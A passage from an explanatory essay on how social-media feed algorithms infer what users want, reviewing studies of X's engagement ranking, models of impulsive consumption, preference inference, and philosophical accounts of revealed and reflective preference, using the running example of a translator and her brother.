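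Earlier studies found that emotional tweets get more engagement, but people might see such tweets simply because they follow emotional people. Comparing the algorithm's picks with the newest tweets from the accounts the same person follows largely rules out that explanation. The results below are differences between the two sets, in standard deviations of the answers about the newest tweets.

| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological order |
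|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

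Participants were slightly keener on the algorithm's tweets overall, but slightly less keen on its political ones. Milli and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and the standard deviation on such a scale can't be much more than 1. The gap for political tweets is therefore equivalent to moving at most about 18 in every 100 answers down one step, from "yes" to "indifferent" or from "indifferent" to "no".

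Twitter's own randomized tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it succeeded by that measure. In the survey, it did barely better than chronological order, and worse on politics. Even a small loss to chronological order is awkward for a personalized filter, since listing the newest tweets takes no knowledge of the user's tastes.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also had to consider every tweet, though they would normally have scrolled past many. The feelings they reported were immediate reactions. Testing whether a feed changes people's views for longer requires experiments such as the seven-week one on X summarized by Nature Asia (2026).

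### Ranking by the survey answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that used the survey as its label. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged, they kept the ten that person rated highest on the question about wanting to see more, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were happier than those in the algorithm's feed, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

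The survey-ranked feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side than the algorithm's feed, but about as many on the other side. It was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. The two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about the two sides.

Milli and colleagues doubt that favouring one's own side is a reflex that more careful questions would remove. They contrast their results with a study of Facebook that defined groups by race or religion, where engagement ranking showed people more from their own group and ranking by stated preference showed them less. Political loyalty may be a more deliberate preference than loyalty to a racial or religious group. If so, a filter that shows the translator insults aimed only at her opponents might be following her stated preferences.

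The rule for breaking ties also mattered. Suppose somebody answers "yes" to 14 of the 20 tweets. The ranking drops the other six, then drops four of the 14 at random. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties by preferring tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not tilt further towards the user's own side. The users' survey answers left these ties unresolved, and the researchers chose the criterion for breaking them.

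A real platform would also have far more than twenty tweets to choose from. The algorithm had already picked about half of the tweets in this test, so there may have been few civil ones from the other side. People might have said they wanted those if they had seen them.

### When a reply is an objection

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the posts X selects with what people value in life. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. Each filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, which include tolerance, dominance and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from the "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the person follows. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds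 amplify outrage*, the team rated the posts in both feeds on the same 19 values and compared the ratings with each person's answers.

Suppose posts that express dominance make up 5% of the translator's "Following" feed and 10% of her "For You" feed, which means the algorithm has amplified them. Suppose also that she rates dominance low. If the algorithm also amplifies other values she rates low and shows her fewer posts that express the values she rates highly, the correlation between her ratings and its amplification is negative.

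Epstein and colleagues found a negative correlation overall, although posts from followed accounts did reflect users' values, according to passages quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Stanford's summary attributes the mismatch to people engaging more with content they disagree with. That explanation seems too broad, because Epstein told 404 Media that the meaningful misalignment appeared in replies, which were only 6.8% of interactions. Most interactions were likes and reposts.

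A small share of interactions can still have a large effect. If 68 of 1,000 interactions are replies and the other 932 are all likes, the weights of August 2026 give the replies 68 × 5 = 340 points and the likes 932 × 0.5 = 466, so replies make up 42% of the total. This example is simplified, since real interactions include reposts and other actions, and the weights may have been different in 2024.

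The reply label doesn't distinguish approval from objection. If the translator answers her colleague with "Thank you, this worked" and the politician with "This is disgraceful", the log records a 1 for both. The model correctly learns that she tends to reply to posts like the politician's. The mistake is in the ranking formula, which gives every predicted reply a positive weight, so her objection raises the ranking of similar posts. If she objects to the next one too, that reply becomes another training example.

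In an article for Fast Company Middle East, the researchers wrote that the content the algorithm amplified was more than four times more misaligned for Democrats than for Republicans, and that Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to. This ratio is hard to judge without the size of the correlations, since −0.02 and −0.08 differ by the same factor as −0.1 and −0.4. Epstein suggested a simpler possible explanation to 404 Media, that X has more right-wing content overall.

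The study was observational, so it can't show how much of the misalignment came from replies. People choose the accounts they follow, so almost any set of strangers' posts would probably suit their values less well. That could make "For You" look worse than "Following" even if the algorithm learned nothing from replies. But it would not explain why the posts people replied to were the ones that clashed with their values.

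X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, accepted much of the diagnosis. After 404 Media published its article in August 2026, he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke angry responses), but that this was "no longer true". He said X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts a month earlier, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, so a predicted reply counts four times as much, rather than 15 times, if the two people follow each other and the post is original.

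If the translator's colleague followed her back, the bonus would raise his post's score from 0.19 to 0.34, still below the politician's 0.44. If her predicted chance of replying to him also rose from 1% to 2%, his post would score 0.54 and rank first. The bonus uses friendship as a proxy for friendly replies, but it does not change the politician's score, where her angry reply still counts in his favour.

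A newer measure targets posts that fish for replies. X's software labels these posts, and according to X's description of the label, predicted replies to them no longer count in the ranking. Mick thinks the rule is probably in force but could not confirm it because one switch is missing from the public code. Even if it is in force, the politician could still provoke her without fishing for replies.

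### Feeds ranked by value

Some of the same researchers have built an alternative that ranks posts by the user's values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to judge how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values. A post's score combines these judgements with weights that reflect how much of each value the user wants to see.

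Suppose the translator gives caring a weight of 1 and dominance a weight of −1. If the language model rates her colleague's post 0.6 for caring and 0 for dominance, the post scores 0.6. If it rates the politician's post 0 for caring and 0.8 for dominance, that post scores −0.8. This reverses X's order, and her habit of arguing with politicians doesn't affect the ranking.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on participants' own X feeds in two experiments, with 141 and 250 people. In the first, the weights came from a questionnaire about values. In the second, participants set the weights with controls and watched the feed change. Everyone then saw two unlabelled versions of their feed, one ranked by their values and one in X's order, and tried to tell which was which.

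People could tell the feeds apart, but less reliably as the feeds combined more values. This is probably because a feed that emphasizes only caring is easy to recognize, while one that balances six values contains posts that rank highly for six different reasons. The decline levelled off as the number of values grew.

Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the order differed greatly from X's, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06. Kendall's tau is the share of post pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0.06 means they put about 53% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

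The experiments show that users' settings visibly changed the feed. But users can recognize a feed without preferring it. The translator, for example, might correctly identify the caring feed and still go back to the other one because it is funnier.

The method also assumes that people's values in life predict which posts they want to see. Schwartz's theory holds that values apply across situations, and participants often chose settings that matched their own values. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also cite research in which some people wanted to avoid unreliable posts, while others wanted to see the false claims their relatives were reading so they could discuss those claims with them. The two groups may care equally about honesty and still want to see different posts.

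When 404 Media asked about echo chambers, Epstein called feeds that only echo a person's values "a very scary and dark reality." He said he had no data but speculated that many people care about seeing diverse posts. A ranking that scores every post by how well it fits the user's values could not satisfy that wish unless it also scored variety.

### The survey answer as a label

All of these studies compare X's feed with users' survey answers. Like engagement, those answers are an imperfect measure of what users want and value.

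When asked what they want, people may describe the reader they would like to be. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) examined how young adults would arrange an ideal news feed. The participants distinguished clearly between posts that attract engagement and posts that ought to have priority, and their choices partly reflected concern about what other people should see. A participant might put a long report on local housing at the top because voters should know about it, and then never read it. A filter trained on that answer would fill her feed with reports she skips. It is hard to tell whether she skips them because she is tired or because she isn't interested, and models of users who act against their own wishes are meant to separate the two.

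Another problem is that surveys usually ask about one post at a time. Suppose the translator would answer "yes" to ten posts about an election and two about gardening. If each "yes" is worth one point, any ten of these posts score ten. She might much prefer eight election posts and two gardening posts to ten election posts, but the survey gives her no way to say so. The young adults judged feeds as a whole, weighing the balance of perspectives and trading trustworthiness against relevance. The study therefore recommends controls that act on the entire feed, not just single items.

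X's engineers decided how much variety a feed should have without asking users. After adding up the predictions, the software reduces the score of an author's second post to 62.5% of its original value and the third to 43.75%. A later step penalizes posts that are too similar to each other. The engineers could not use a survey about single posts to check whether they had chosen the right amount of variety.

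What users say they want can also depend on how they are asked. The translator might say she doesn't want to see more tweets like the politician's, and his post might clash with the values she reports in a questionnaire. Yet she might place it high in an ideal news feed because she thinks voters ought to know what he is saying. All three are stated preferences, but only the last would support X's decision to show her the post.

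Even when everyone is asked the same question, the answers can be ambiguous. Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted to see tweets "like" the one shown. If the translator says no to an insulting tweet about rents, she could be rejecting the subject, the author or the insult. If she is rejecting the insult but the filter treats her answer as a rejection of the subject, it will hide housing news from her and keep showing her insults.

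Survey answers are also rare outside research. X's code reserves a place for a survey in the feed, but most of the time the software has only behavioural data. Milli and colleagues point to methods that use engagement only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want. These methods use the answers of people who respond to a survey to train a model on which clicks go with a "yes", then apply the model to everyone else. If the people who answer click for different reasons from those who ignore the survey, the model will misjudge what the second group wants, and the answers needed to reveal the error will be missing.

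## What behaviour alone can reveal about a user's wishes

A platform has few survey answers but many records of what people did. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine how much those records could reveal at best, if the platform had all the behavioural data it wanted and no motive except to please its users. They begin with an example set at a party.

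A host sees a guest finish a bowl of chips and refills it, reasoning that someone who eats so many chips must want more. The guest finishes those too, but later wishes the host had moved the bowl. The host was generous and attentive, but made the guest's evening slightly worse by assuming that people want whatever they eat. That assumption would probably have been right if the bowl had held salad.

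### A reader in two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this story into a model of someone reading a feed. The reader has an impulsive part, which reacts to the current post, and a deliberate part, which looks ahead. The model takes the deliberate part's preferences to be what the reader really wants, which is an assumption and not a finding. Three things happen with each post:

1. If the deliberate part was still interested, it stays interested with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, later posts in that session are worth nothing to it.
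2. With probability *p*, the post appeals to the impulsive part, and the reader goes on to the next post without considering whether to leave.
3. If the post has no such appeal, the deliberate part decides. It stays if it is still interested and leaves if it has had enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness" and *q* its "span". Their model also includes *v*, the average value of a post while the reader's interest lasts, and *W*, the value of spending the same time elsewhere.

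On average, interest lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) posts, each with a net gain of *v* − *W*. Impulse then holds the reader for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts, each with a loss of *W*. Adding these up gives the expected totals for a session:

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Engagement here is the number of posts read. The deliberate part also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the impulsive part will behave. If the expected utility is negative, the reader doesn't open the app, and total engagement and total utility are both 0.

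Say that *W* is 1 for the translator, a post on X is worth 1.6 to her while she is interested, and *q* is 0.8, so she wants to read five posts in an average session. X's engineers now make the feed more moreish and change nothing else:

| Moreishness *p* | Posts read | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers who kept every change that lengthened sessions would approve each step from five posts to eight, although each step leaves her worse off. The next step would make her stop visiting, because she would then be better off staying away. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users quit "cold turkey".

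Better content can lengthen sessions too. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.875, the average session also grows from five posts to eight, but the translator's utility rises from 3 to 4.8. The average session length doesn't show which of these changes the engineers made.

Looking at every session instead of the average wouldn't always help, because in this model swapping the values of *p* and *q* can change a user's utility without changing the distribution of session lengths. If a post is worth 4 to the translator, a feed with *q* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.5 gives her a utility of 14. Swapping the two values lowers it to 2.

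### Telling chips from salad

Longer sessions are a good sign if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that under these conditions, a platform that maximizes engagement comes close to maximizing utility. Both conditions matter. Even content that isn't moreish can hold people longer without giving them more value, as when a long series of instructional videos teaches the same thing as a single short one.

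Content can also be both moreish and enjoyable. Suppose the translator's value per post rises with moreishness, from 1.6 when *p* is 0 to 2 when *p* is 0.5 and 2.24 when *p* is 0.8. Her sessions grow from 5 posts to 6 and then 9, while her utility rises from 3 to 4 and then falls to 2.2. Engagement increases both times, so it wrongly suggests that the second change also helped her.

A platform could separate the cases by asking people how long they had meant to stay. If the translator meant to read five posts but read eight, the three extra posts equal *p*/(1 − *p*), so *p* is 0.75. The platform shouldn't simply minimize this excess, though, because a person who never visits has no excess.

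A platform could also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming. If a change makes sessions longer but some people stop returning, it more likely made the content harder to stop consuming than more valuable.

Another test is to suggest a break partway through the feed. Users who are still interested will carry on, while those held by impulse get a chance to leave. If autoplay greatly increases viewing of celebrity gossip but barely affects science videos, impulse probably drives more of the gossip viewing.

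These tests rely on the designer's understanding of how a break or automatic playback affects people. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions "cannot be inferred from data alone".

### One habit, three explanations

We could calculate *p* only because the model specifies how the translator goes wrong: impulse keeps her reading too long. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know whether or how a person goes wrong.

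The setup otherwise makes the observer's task as easy as possible. The observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and only has to divide it into a reward function and a planner. The reward function records how much the person wants each thing, and the planner turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, laziness, bias and forgetfulness.

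For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. So a user's observed policy alone cannot rule out any set of wants.

Imagine that the translator opens gossipy newsletters every morning and leaves mail from the tax office unread. At least three explanations fit this habit perfectly:

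| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To read gossip and ignore the tax office | She always does what serves her wants best |
| To read tax mail and ignore gossip | She always does what serves her wants worst |
| Nothing in particular | She opens gossip and ignores tax mail whatever she wants |

A filter built on the top row would promote the newsletters, and one built on the middle row would promote the tax mail. The bottom row gives no reason to promote either. Watching her for another year wouldn't show which row is right, since all three explanations predict the same behaviour.

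A friend would probably reject all three explanations and say that she wants to keep up with her taxes, enjoys some gossip and puts off anything that worries her. Scientists often use Occam's razor, choosing the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, the friend's explanation is probably not the simplest.

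Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. The three explanations in the table need very little more. The top row, for example, adds only that whatever she does has a reward of 1, everything else has 0, and she picks the highest reward. The friend's explanation also has to specify how much each letter worries her, how much worry delays her, and how much she would mind a fine.

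Even after somehow excluding the explanations in the table, the observer could not use simplicity to choose between the friend's view and its opposite. The opposite view reverses everything the friend thinks she wants and has the planner work against these reversed wants. It produces the same behaviour, and its description is hardly any longer.

The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, because in a contrived language any explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, and they support this with informal arguments. For example, they point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, so a sensible explanation must contain information that the behaviour doesn't.

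### What narrows the choice

People always rely on assumptions to understand each other, so this result is not alarming. The translator's friends, for example, would mostly agree about her tax mail. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest, given sufficient data.

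In the translator's case, the modest assumptions that people want something and don't consistently work against it rule out the bottom two rows of the table. That leaves the top row, where she doesn't care about her taxes, and the friend's explanation, where she does.

Other evidence could decide between them. She may say on Sunday that she regrets ignoring the tax office, or block newsletters until noon, or ask a colleague to nag her. These are also behaviour, and one could explain them too by assuming a sufficiently perverse planner. They count as evidence only if people's regrets and precautions usually reflect what they want, which is a much weaker assumption than that every click reflects what they want.

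Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. Their example is a poker player, Alice, who matches Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. Her move is the same in both cases, but an observer who could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which outcome she wanted. With a human player, the observer would need to know what the relevant brain activity means.

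In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that designers of algorithms in general should try to infer the state of mind behind an action instead of only predicting the action. A program that copies a radiologist's quick diagnoses, for instance, may not match the judgement the radiologist would reach on reflection.

### Limits that people set for themselves

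Both theories depend on the premise that people often act against their own wishes. If that were rare, inferring wishes from behaviour would do little harm. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested the premise with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded how long they used their phones. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

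A randomly selected group could also use the app to set daily time limits. A change to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to use the feature, but 78% set limits that actually restricted their use. Over 12 weeks, access to the feature reduced time on the six kinds of app by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People would give up an average payment of $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks.

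These results are hard to explain if every minute on the phone was a minute the person wanted to spend there. Someone who was happy with an hour on Instagram would have no reason to pay for a feature that cut it short. People with access to the limits were also less likely to report using their phones mindlessly or for longer than they intended.

A separate, randomly chosen group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, in which using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow.

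They combine the two experiments in an economic model and estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use these apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. The measured effect of the limits was less than half of that. Most of the difference comes from the model's assumption that lower use today would weaken tomorrow's habit. A policy brief by the same economists (Hamilton Project, 2026) puts the reduction at about one-third.

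The participants had answered advertisements for the study, which took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. The surveys also guided people through setting limits to match their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the host's mistake is common on phones. It also suggests the mistake is far from universal, since about two-thirds of use would remain even in the model.

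For a filter, the main drawback is that people set limits in minutes per app. If the translator limits herself to 20 minutes a day on X and would otherwise have spent 30, we can infer that she wants less of something, but not whether it's the politician, her colleague or both. X's engineers could use her limit to help decide when to stop showing posts to her, but not to label any one post.

### Quick choices and careful ones

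Some kinds of behaviour may reflect people's wishes better than others. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people show more bias when they choose quickly, and whether algorithms trained on quick choices inherit that bias.

In the researchers' first laboratory experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a name gave no information about the film. Some participants had 5 minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds, and the others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

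Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, and unhurried participants were 1.4 points more likely. But in a second experiment, with 753 white men, the differences were 0.5 points for the hurried and 0.8 for the unhurried, and neither was statistically significant.

The researchers then trained separate algorithms on the hurried and unhurried choices and used both to rank films for the same set of people. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on hurried choices placed recommendations from a person's own group 2.7 positions higher than others, compared with about 1 position for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. In the second, the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 positions, even though the hurried men had shown no more bias than the unhurried ones.

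An algorithm can expose weak patterns by averaging out the noise in individual choices, as Agan and colleagues explain, but one trained on a few thousand choices can also turn chance differences into a ranking. The laboratory evidence that hurry increases bias is therefore suggestive at best. Agan (2025) registered a follow-up, also called *Automating Automaticity*, with 3,200 participants and time limits as short as one minute. According to the registration, the smallest difference the new experiments could reliably detect is 2.1 points, larger than the 1.7-point gap in the first experiment. The entry, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

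The evidence from Facebook is stronger. Agan and colleagues asked 662 American users to share their screens and rate the posts from people that appeared in the first 60 items of their News Feed, on a scale from "can skip" to "definitely want to". Among posts that users wanted to see equally, Facebook placed those from people of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher than those from people of other races. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, posts from the user's own religious group ranked 1.11 positions higher.

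Facebook also suggests new friends, and people report giving more thought to choosing friends than to posts. The researchers found no detectable group bias in the suggestions in either country. This fits the idea that careful choices produce fairer training data, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways that could also explain the result. In addition, for suggested friends the researchers asked how familiar each person was, not how much the user wanted to see them.

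For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% of the last ten they had interacted with. An algorithm that learned from those interactions would overestimate how much users wanted posts from people of their own race.

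Agan and colleagues propose using the difference between quick and careful actions to correct the ranking. Suppose the translator often pauses over posts about celebrity divorces but almost never shares them, while she both pauses over and shares posts about contracts. If sharing takes more thought than pausing, the gap suggests that pausing overstates her interest in divorces. A platform could estimate this gap for each type of content and rank types with larger gaps lower. The platform would still have to assume that the gap reflects impulse, since she might be happy to read about divorces but embarrassed to share them.

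### Clicks meant for the algorithm

Careful actions can also mislead. If the translator knows that X learns from her likes, she may like a post to influence what she sees next, whatever she thinks of the post. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the view that such behaviour is probably limited and that most people simply choose the item they prefer.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the data from 657. The player chose songs at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the recommendations. Before one of the listening sessions, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a control group nothing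 about how it worked.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most to the algorithm liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. Some participants may just have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But the people told about listening time also used likes and dislikes less than the control group, although nobody had told them to. This suggests that many people already believe likes train an algorithm, and stop bothering with them when they think it will use something else.

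The researchers also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. This group gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm their tastes. The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory, where platforms seldom explain what their algorithms learn from.

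When Cen and colleagues asked participants about their behaviour on real platforms, about 47% of the answers described deliberate attempts to influence recommendations. The figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its totals varied considerably across ten attempts. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Another avoided "liking" songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar artists.

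A user can sometimes get a better feed by not clicking on things he likes. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a viewer who likes 90% of horror films and 40% of comedies. If he clicks on everything he likes, the platform gives him an equal mix of the two, and he likes 65% of it. If he ignores every comedy, the platform gives him only horror, and he likes 90% of it, but his clicks then wrongly suggest that he dislikes all comedies.

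Some users may click on behalf of other people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models "activist" users who change their ratings to make a platform show certain content more widely. In the model, this leaves nobody worse off, but a high rating no longer shows how much the user enjoyed the item.

Strategic clicking complicates the correction that Agan and colleagues propose. A like may take more thought than a pause and so be less impulsive, but users can also more easily use it to steer the algorithm. If the translator clicks "like" on her colleague's dull posts about late payments to push the politician's posts out of her feed, a platform that gives more weight to likes than to pauses will treat those clicks as evidence that she enjoys her colleague's advice.

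Users' attempts to steer their recommendations also complicate the tests platforms use to compare algorithms. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm might receive more likes because people are unhappy with its recommendations and are trying to correct them. Engineers who interpreted those likes as approval would keep an algorithm that users disliked.

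## Reflective preference as the standard of correctness

The translator thought over her mail that Sunday evening, but her brother has never thought hard about his. He opens every celebrity newsletter he gets, yet says he wants fewer of them. His mail program still has to sort the next one, without a considered preference to go by.

Whether the program should hide a message depends on which facts about the user count. Economists and philosophers argued about this long before mail filters existed, and their accounts lead to different answers.

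### What he chooses

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* explains that he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that person better off. Suppose a shopper with $20 buys four magazines at $3 each and two coffees at $4 each. Magazines then fall to $2 and coffees rise to $5. Her old basket now costs $18, so she can still afford it and can't be worse off. If she buys a different basket, her choice reveals that she prefers the new one, without anyone having to ask her.

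The brother could open a news summary every morning, but he opens the newsletter instead. On this view, the newsletter belongs at the top even if he says he wants fewer newsletters.

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, argued that choices reveal preferences only if we assume something about why people make them. He gave the example of two prisoners who can each shorten their own sentence by confessing, although both would be better off if neither confessed than if both did. If both stay silent out of a sense of obligation, an observer who infers their preferences from their choices will conclude that each prefers a longer sentence.

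The brother's motive may be just as misleading. Perhaps his partner writes one of the newsletters and he opens it out of loyalty. His choices also depend on his beliefs. If he opens them all because he thinks one will contain a code for cheap concert tickets, he wants the code and may not care about the gossip. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) lists this "argument from belief" as one of the two most common objections to treating preferences as nothing more than patterns in choice. The other is that a pattern can't cause the choices that make it up, so "he prefers gossip" would no longer explain why he opens the mail.

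Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that even calling someone's choices inconsistent requires information beyond the choices themselves. Suppose the brother picks a film column over mild gossip, but picks the mild gossip when a lurid scandal sheet is also in his inbox. These choices seem contradictory in the log, but they are consistent if his rule is to enjoy some gossip and never read the trashiest item on offer.

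### What he wants to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to desires about desires. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as read the newsletter, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that produces action. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a therapist who wants to feel an addict's craving, to understand his patients better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

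Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his distinction suggests a test for the filter, which is whether the brother wants his appetite for gossip to determine what he reads. If he wants it not to, the filter should hide the newsletters even though he would open them.

"I want fewer" might express that wish, or it might mean only that his inbox is too full, a first-order complaint that a side folder would fix. He may also not care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a "wanton", and a man who has never thought about his newsletters may be one with respect to them, in which case the test can't determine the correct label for the filter.

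Even when someone has a second-order wish, it isn't obvious why it should prevail. The brother might be ashamed of liking gossip only because his sister teases him, and also wish that he weren't so easily shamed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper about AI systems that influence people's preferences, points out more generally that when preferences have several layers, it is unclear which one has authority. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later articles rely more on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire, which the brother hasn't done with either of his.

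### What he would want if he knew more

In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from their true preferences, which he treats as authoritative. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

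Harsanyi also insists on "preference autonomy", meaning that a person's own wants must be the final test of what is good for them. A filter that followed this principle could hide the newsletters only if the brother himself would reject them under those conditions, not on the grounds that gossip is trivial.

Suppose he thinks the newsletters take five minutes a day when they take forty, and he keeps saying he has no time to practise the guitar. If knowing the true figure would change his mind, his true preference is for fewer newsletters. But he might still want as many, since good information doesn't lead everyone to the same answer. Harsanyi's later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly. Harsanyi presumes that most patients would choose the drugs.

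The later paper also rules out "spurious" preferences, including those that people pretend to have because they seem sophisticated, and may come to believe they have. The brother's complaint that he reads too much gossip could be an example, since it is a respectable thing to say. When a drug addict says he wants to stop, Harsanyi accepts a willingness to seek medical help as a sign that the wish is serious. A developer could look for a similar sign by checking whether the brother has ever clicked "unsubscribe".

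The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a different test in 1979, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person pictures the relevant facts vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments, and a desire is rational if it survives. The brother would have to picture the forty minutes and the unplayed guitar each morning as he reached for his phone. If the urge faded, the newsletters should be filtered out. But a stubborn habit could survive even if he thought it pointless, so the newsletters might pass Brandt's test but fail Harsanyi's.

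Peter Railton's 1986 version addresses a problem with full information. A fully informed brother would have no use for tomorrow's newsletter, because he would already know what it said. Railton therefore asks what the informed person would want his actual, less informed self to want. The informed brother would take his actual self's weaknesses into account. If he knew that his actual self would otherwise spend the same forty minutes on a gambling site, he might want that self to keep reading the newsletters.

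### Whether the informed self can speak for him

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that a fully informed self could judge which life is best for a person. It would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and Sobel argued that knowing one life can interfere with knowing another. Someone who has followed world news for decades can't find out what it is like never to have heard any. If the informed self tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how it experiences the later ones. If it forgets each life before starting the next, it still has to recall them all at the end to compare them, and it isn't clear whose tastes it should use.

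Rosati argued that so much knowledge would change a person's character, and that the brother might have no reason to accept advice from the person he would become. A man who had read everything might find celebrity news unbearable, much as the brother would now find cartoons for toddlers. Railton's wording helps a little, because the informed self has to consider the brother's actual situation, but it doesn't explain why the brother should listen to him.

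These objections seem much stronger for whole lives than for newsletters. The brother can spend a month with the newsletters and a month without them, then compare the two months without having become a different person. The difficulty returns if a filter makes thousands of such decisions over many years, because those decisions may change the person making the comparison.

### Discarding the mistakes

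In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid relying on imaginary selves. Roughly, their basic rule ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They also separate the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the time of choosing or how the options are displayed, which can affect a choice but which a planner treats as irrelevant to its value.

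Imagine that the brother chooses between a morning with the newsletter and a morning without it in three situations:

| Situation | His choice |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m., and the subject line names the story | With |
| 8 a.m., and the subject line hides the story | With |
| Sunday evening, picking next week's mail from a list | Without |

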